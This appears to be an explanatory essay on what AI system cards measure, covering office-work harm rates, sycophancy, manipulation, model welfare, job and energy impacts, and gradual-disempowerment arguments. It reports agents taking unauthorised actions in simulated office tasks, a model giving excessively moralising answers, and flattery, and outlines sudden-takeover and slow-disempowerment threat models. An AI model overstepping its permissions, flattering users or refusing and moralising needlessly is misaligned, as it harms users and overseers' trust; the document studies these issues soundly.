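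The scores can also show how much a harm depends on the product around the model. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol did something unauthorised or otherwise harmful in 18.8% of tests, and the newer Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI added the instructions that tell its agents when to ask for permission, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate dropped to 8.0%, while Astra's fell only slightly, to 3.0%.

In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reported worse results on suicide and self-harm. It said it had largely dealt with the problems through a similar fix, changing the standing instructions in its own app, and that it was working on a fix in training for later models. Other companies that build products on Claude write their own instructions, so the change would not have protected their users.

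Anthropic measured two opposite ways Claude Sonnet 5 could treat users badly. The model flattered users markedly less than the previous Sonnet model did, but it gave excessively discouraging or moralising answers slightly more often. A company that measured only flattery could reduce it by making the model unpleasant, and its results would show only the improvement.

Google has done the most on manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives it 15 pages, compared with 12 for weapons and 7 for cybersecurity, although length is a poor measure of quality.

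Google DeepMind (2026) describes the critical level for manipulation as exploratory and limits it to direct conversations with an AI. Posts that a model writes for a thousand fake accounts may therefore fall outside it if nobody talks to the accounts. Anthropic's test for help with influence campaigns comes closer to covering such posts.

Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses to train Claude's values, instructs Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate control over society. This instruction covers a coup better than it covers a few companies slowly gaining control of most computing power and expertise, because a model can refuse to help with a coup, but companies can grow without its agreement.

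Some of Google's model cards remain very short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for more on the model's limitations and acceptable uses. Mitchell's team wanted every card to explain what a model was for and where it failed.

### Harm to the model itself

Anthropic's welfare assessments concern possible harm to the AI model itself, which most rules about harm don't cover. Nobody knows whether an AI model can have experiences that are good or bad for it. If it can, training and testing could harm it long before the public uses it.

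Anthropic ran what it called a streamlined assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, covering the model's attitude to its circumstances and its apparent mood during training and use. Anthropic has also asked models to estimate the chance that they are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Opus 5 put its own chance at 41%, compared with 24% for a Mythos model. After Opus 5 received the draft system card and extensive internal documents, its estimate fell to between 15% and 35%.

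These figures are weak evidence about welfare. Anthropic trains Claude in how to think and talk about itself, and an estimate that changes so much with what the model reads may mostly reflect that reading. Mowshowitz thought that giving Opus 5 those documents unfairly biased the result.

Some precautions are worth taking anyway because they burden users so little. In August 2025 Anthropic let Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 end persistently abusive conversations, partly for the models' own sake, and very few users would ever have noticed. Withholding a useful medical model from patients to spare the model possible distress would burden people much more, so a reviewer would need far better evidence to justify it.

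### What researchers found when they counted the tests

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divided safety tests into three layers. Capability tests cover what a model produces on its own, human interaction tests cover what happens to people who use it, and systemic impact tests cover effects on institutions, the economy or the environment. The researchers surveyed existing tests and found that most were at the capability layer and few at the others.

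A chatbot that gives medical advice could do well on a capability test and badly on tests at the human interaction and systemic layers. The capability test scores its replies against what doctors would want to see. A human interaction test would check whether patients understand the replies and act on them. A systemic test would check whether clinics then employ fewer nurses or see sicker patients.

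Most of the figures in recent cards still come from the capability layer. In OpenAI's mental health tests, a program plays the user, so the tests don't measure whether people become more or less dependent. Anthropic's biology exercise, by contrast, measures how much people achieve with the model. It tests a weapons risk at the human interaction layer, which suggests that companies can recruit volunteers when they think a danger is serious enough.

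In a larger study, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Anka Reuel, Avijit Ghosh, Jenny Chim and colleagues examined 186 reports that developers published with their models and 183 later sources, mostly by outsiders. They also interviewed developers. They found that companies' reporting on social impact was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time. Outside researchers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and rigorously.

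However, outsiders can't assess every subject without the company's help. A university can test a model for gender bias by comparing its answers to thousands of questions, but it can't measure the data centre's electricity use or find out what the company paid the people who label disturbing content. Developers told Reuel's team that they often gave disclosing such information low priority unless customers or regulators wanted it.

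The study counted what companies published, so it could not detect tests they kept private. It also covered a wide range of developers, and a small laboratory's two-page report is little evidence of OpenAI's practices. Still, the interviews fit the pattern in the table. All three companies test for weapons and cyberattacks, which the California law and the EU Code require them to assess, but neither requires them to count harm to jobs or the environment.

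### Why slow harm might be as serious as a disaster

Safety frameworks concentrate on sudden events partly because sudden events seem worse. Two philosophical and political arguments dispute this.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, distinguishes decisive from accumulative catastrophes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In a decisive catastrophe, a very capable system suddenly takes control or kills everyone. In an accumulative one, manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks, economic disruption and lost trust weaken a society's institutions over many years, until the society collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

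In an invented example, a society starts with 100 points of resilience, and a severe shock will destroy it if it has 60 or fewer. AI-related harm removes 6 points a year, and courts, journalists, voters and engineers restore 4. The society has a net loss of 2 points a year and becomes vulnerable after 20 years, although no single year looks alarming. If it could restore 6 points a year, it would never become vulnerable.

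Societies usually repair themselves, which is a good reason to doubt that collapse is the likely outcome. When factories and television caused serious harm, governments responded with labour laws and broadcasting rules. But repair depends on somebody noticing the damage and tracing it to a cause, which is harder when nobody has been measuring the damage.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann and colleagues make a more specific argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In outline, it runs as follows:

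1. Companies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work and judgment in almost every role.
3. Each organisation comes under competitive pressure to use the substitute, even if its leaders would prefer not to.
4. People then lose much of their leverage, since a strike does little if the employer can run without staff.
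5. Losses in one area weaken people's defences in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for weaker labour laws.
6. Eventually people cannot reverse the change, and institutions stop providing what people need to live well, or even to survive.

This scenario could happen even if every AI system in it did exactly what its owner asked, passed every test in a system card, and never deceived anyone or wanted power.

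One objection is that people could have power without working, since they could still vote and own shares, as pensioners do. Countries that live on oil provide some evidence, because their governments need little tax from their citizens. Many are autocracies, which fits the argument, but Norway is a stable democracy with large oil revenues. It was already a democracy when it found oil, so strong institutions may survive when citizens lose one kind of leverage. It is unknown whether they could survive the loss of most kinds at once, and Norway's government still needs Norwegian workers.

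AI might also help people defend themselves. If everyone had a loyal and very capable adviser, voters might understand a bad law before it passed and organise against it. This could slow the process considerably. Advisers would help less where the problem is competition, because an adviser can warn a translator that she is about to lose her job but can't make her employer pay more than a rival does.

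The weakness I would expect most sceptics to press is the length of the chain.

If each of the six steps had a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 12%, which would be far too large to ignore when the outcome is permanent disempowerment. The 70% is invented, and a reader who thinks step 2 is nearly certain and step 6 very unlikely will get a different answer.

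A reviewer can think job losses matter without accepting either argument. Long unemployment makes people poorer and often ill, even if it doesn't threaten civilisation.

### The case for leaving slow harms out

Defenders of a narrow remit can argue that no single model causes these harms. Withdrawing one model that can do a bookkeeper's work won't save bookkeepers' jobs if employers can switch to a rival's model. They can add that it would be unfair to blame one developer for the total harm, and that blocking one release would not prevent it.

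However, regulators in other industries handle shared harms by measuring each product's contribution. Governments test how much carbon dioxide each car model emits per kilometre, even though no single car causes climate change. The same approach works for an AI model's electricity use. Google estimated in August 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. A billion such prompts a day would use 240 megawatt-hours, or a constant 10 megawatts. The real total could be much higher, because a few long prompts may use far more than the median and the estimate excludes training.

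Emissions from training can also be measured. Meta's 2024 model card for Llama 3.1 put them at 11,390 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local electricity supply, and at zero after counting Meta's purchases of renewable energy. Readers can argue about which figure is fairer because the card gives both.

Job losses are harder to divide up, because their number depends on what employers decide and on what rival models can do. This leads to the second defence, that no test before release can measure such effects. The defence is largely correct, because a laboratory cannot observe before release how many people employers will dismiss the following year.

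But companies accept very uncertain estimates for the dangers they do rate. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. It made them anyway, since even a rough estimate helps decide which scenarios deserve attention. Economists have much more data on unemployment than anyone has on epidemics started with a chatbot's help.

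Companies also run tests that are relevant to jobs, though they present them as measures of progress. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) gave models realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and experienced professionals compared the results with human work without knowing which was which. The best model at the time matched or beat the human in just under half of the tasks. The test doesn't show whether an employer would dismiss staff or ask them to produce more, but it gives some indication of which occupations to watch.

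The strongest defence is that legislatures should judge these effects. Cheaper translation hurts translators but helps people who could never afford one. A company's safety committee has no mandate to choose between these groups, and it would be alarming if a few executives withheld a useful technology because they disliked its possible effects on the labour market. A release committee can also do little except delay the release.

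That is a persuasive argument about who should decide, but it leaves open who should supply the facts. A legislature that wants to help displaced workers needs to know which tasks people are handing over to AI and how fast, and much of that information is in the companies' logs. A company can publish it without claiming a right to decide how to respond. Mitchell's original design would suit this purpose well, since it had developers describe possible harms and let them answer "unknown".

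More disclosure would make system cards longer, and the GPT-6 Astra card is already about as long as a short novel. A compulsory chapter on society could easily fill up with vague warnings like those of 2023. A few standard figures would be more useful, such as the energy used in training and the share of work-related conversations in which users hand over a whole task. Companies could publish that share every six months, because it changes with use and not only with new models.

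### Who measures these effects now

Anthropic publishes something close to the second figure in its Economic Index, separately from its system cards. The first report, in February 2025, sorted Claude conversations by the occupational tasks they resembled. In about 36% of occupations, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks. In 57% of cases users worked with the model on the task, and in 43% they had it do the task for them. The index covers only one company's users and cannot show whether anyone lost a job.

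Economists with access to employment records can better measure AI's effects on work. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll data and found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The studies differ in country, period and method, so both could be right. Neither could have isolated the effect of a single model, but their research questions didn't require it.

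The International Energy Agency estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. That figure includes video streaming and ordinary office software as well as AI, and the agency cannot separate out one model's share without the developer's help.

Competition authorities watch some kinds of concentrated power. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking a few large technology companies to AI developers and to one another. Competition authorities look mainly for harm to competition and consumers, so they might have little reason to act against a company that gained great political influence while keeping its prices low.

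Nobody has an equivalent duty to watch for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how much of the economy still depends on people. The share of national income paid to workers is a rough measure of this, and statistical offices already publish it. But that share also changes with trade, house prices and union strength, so it would give a late and unreliable warning.
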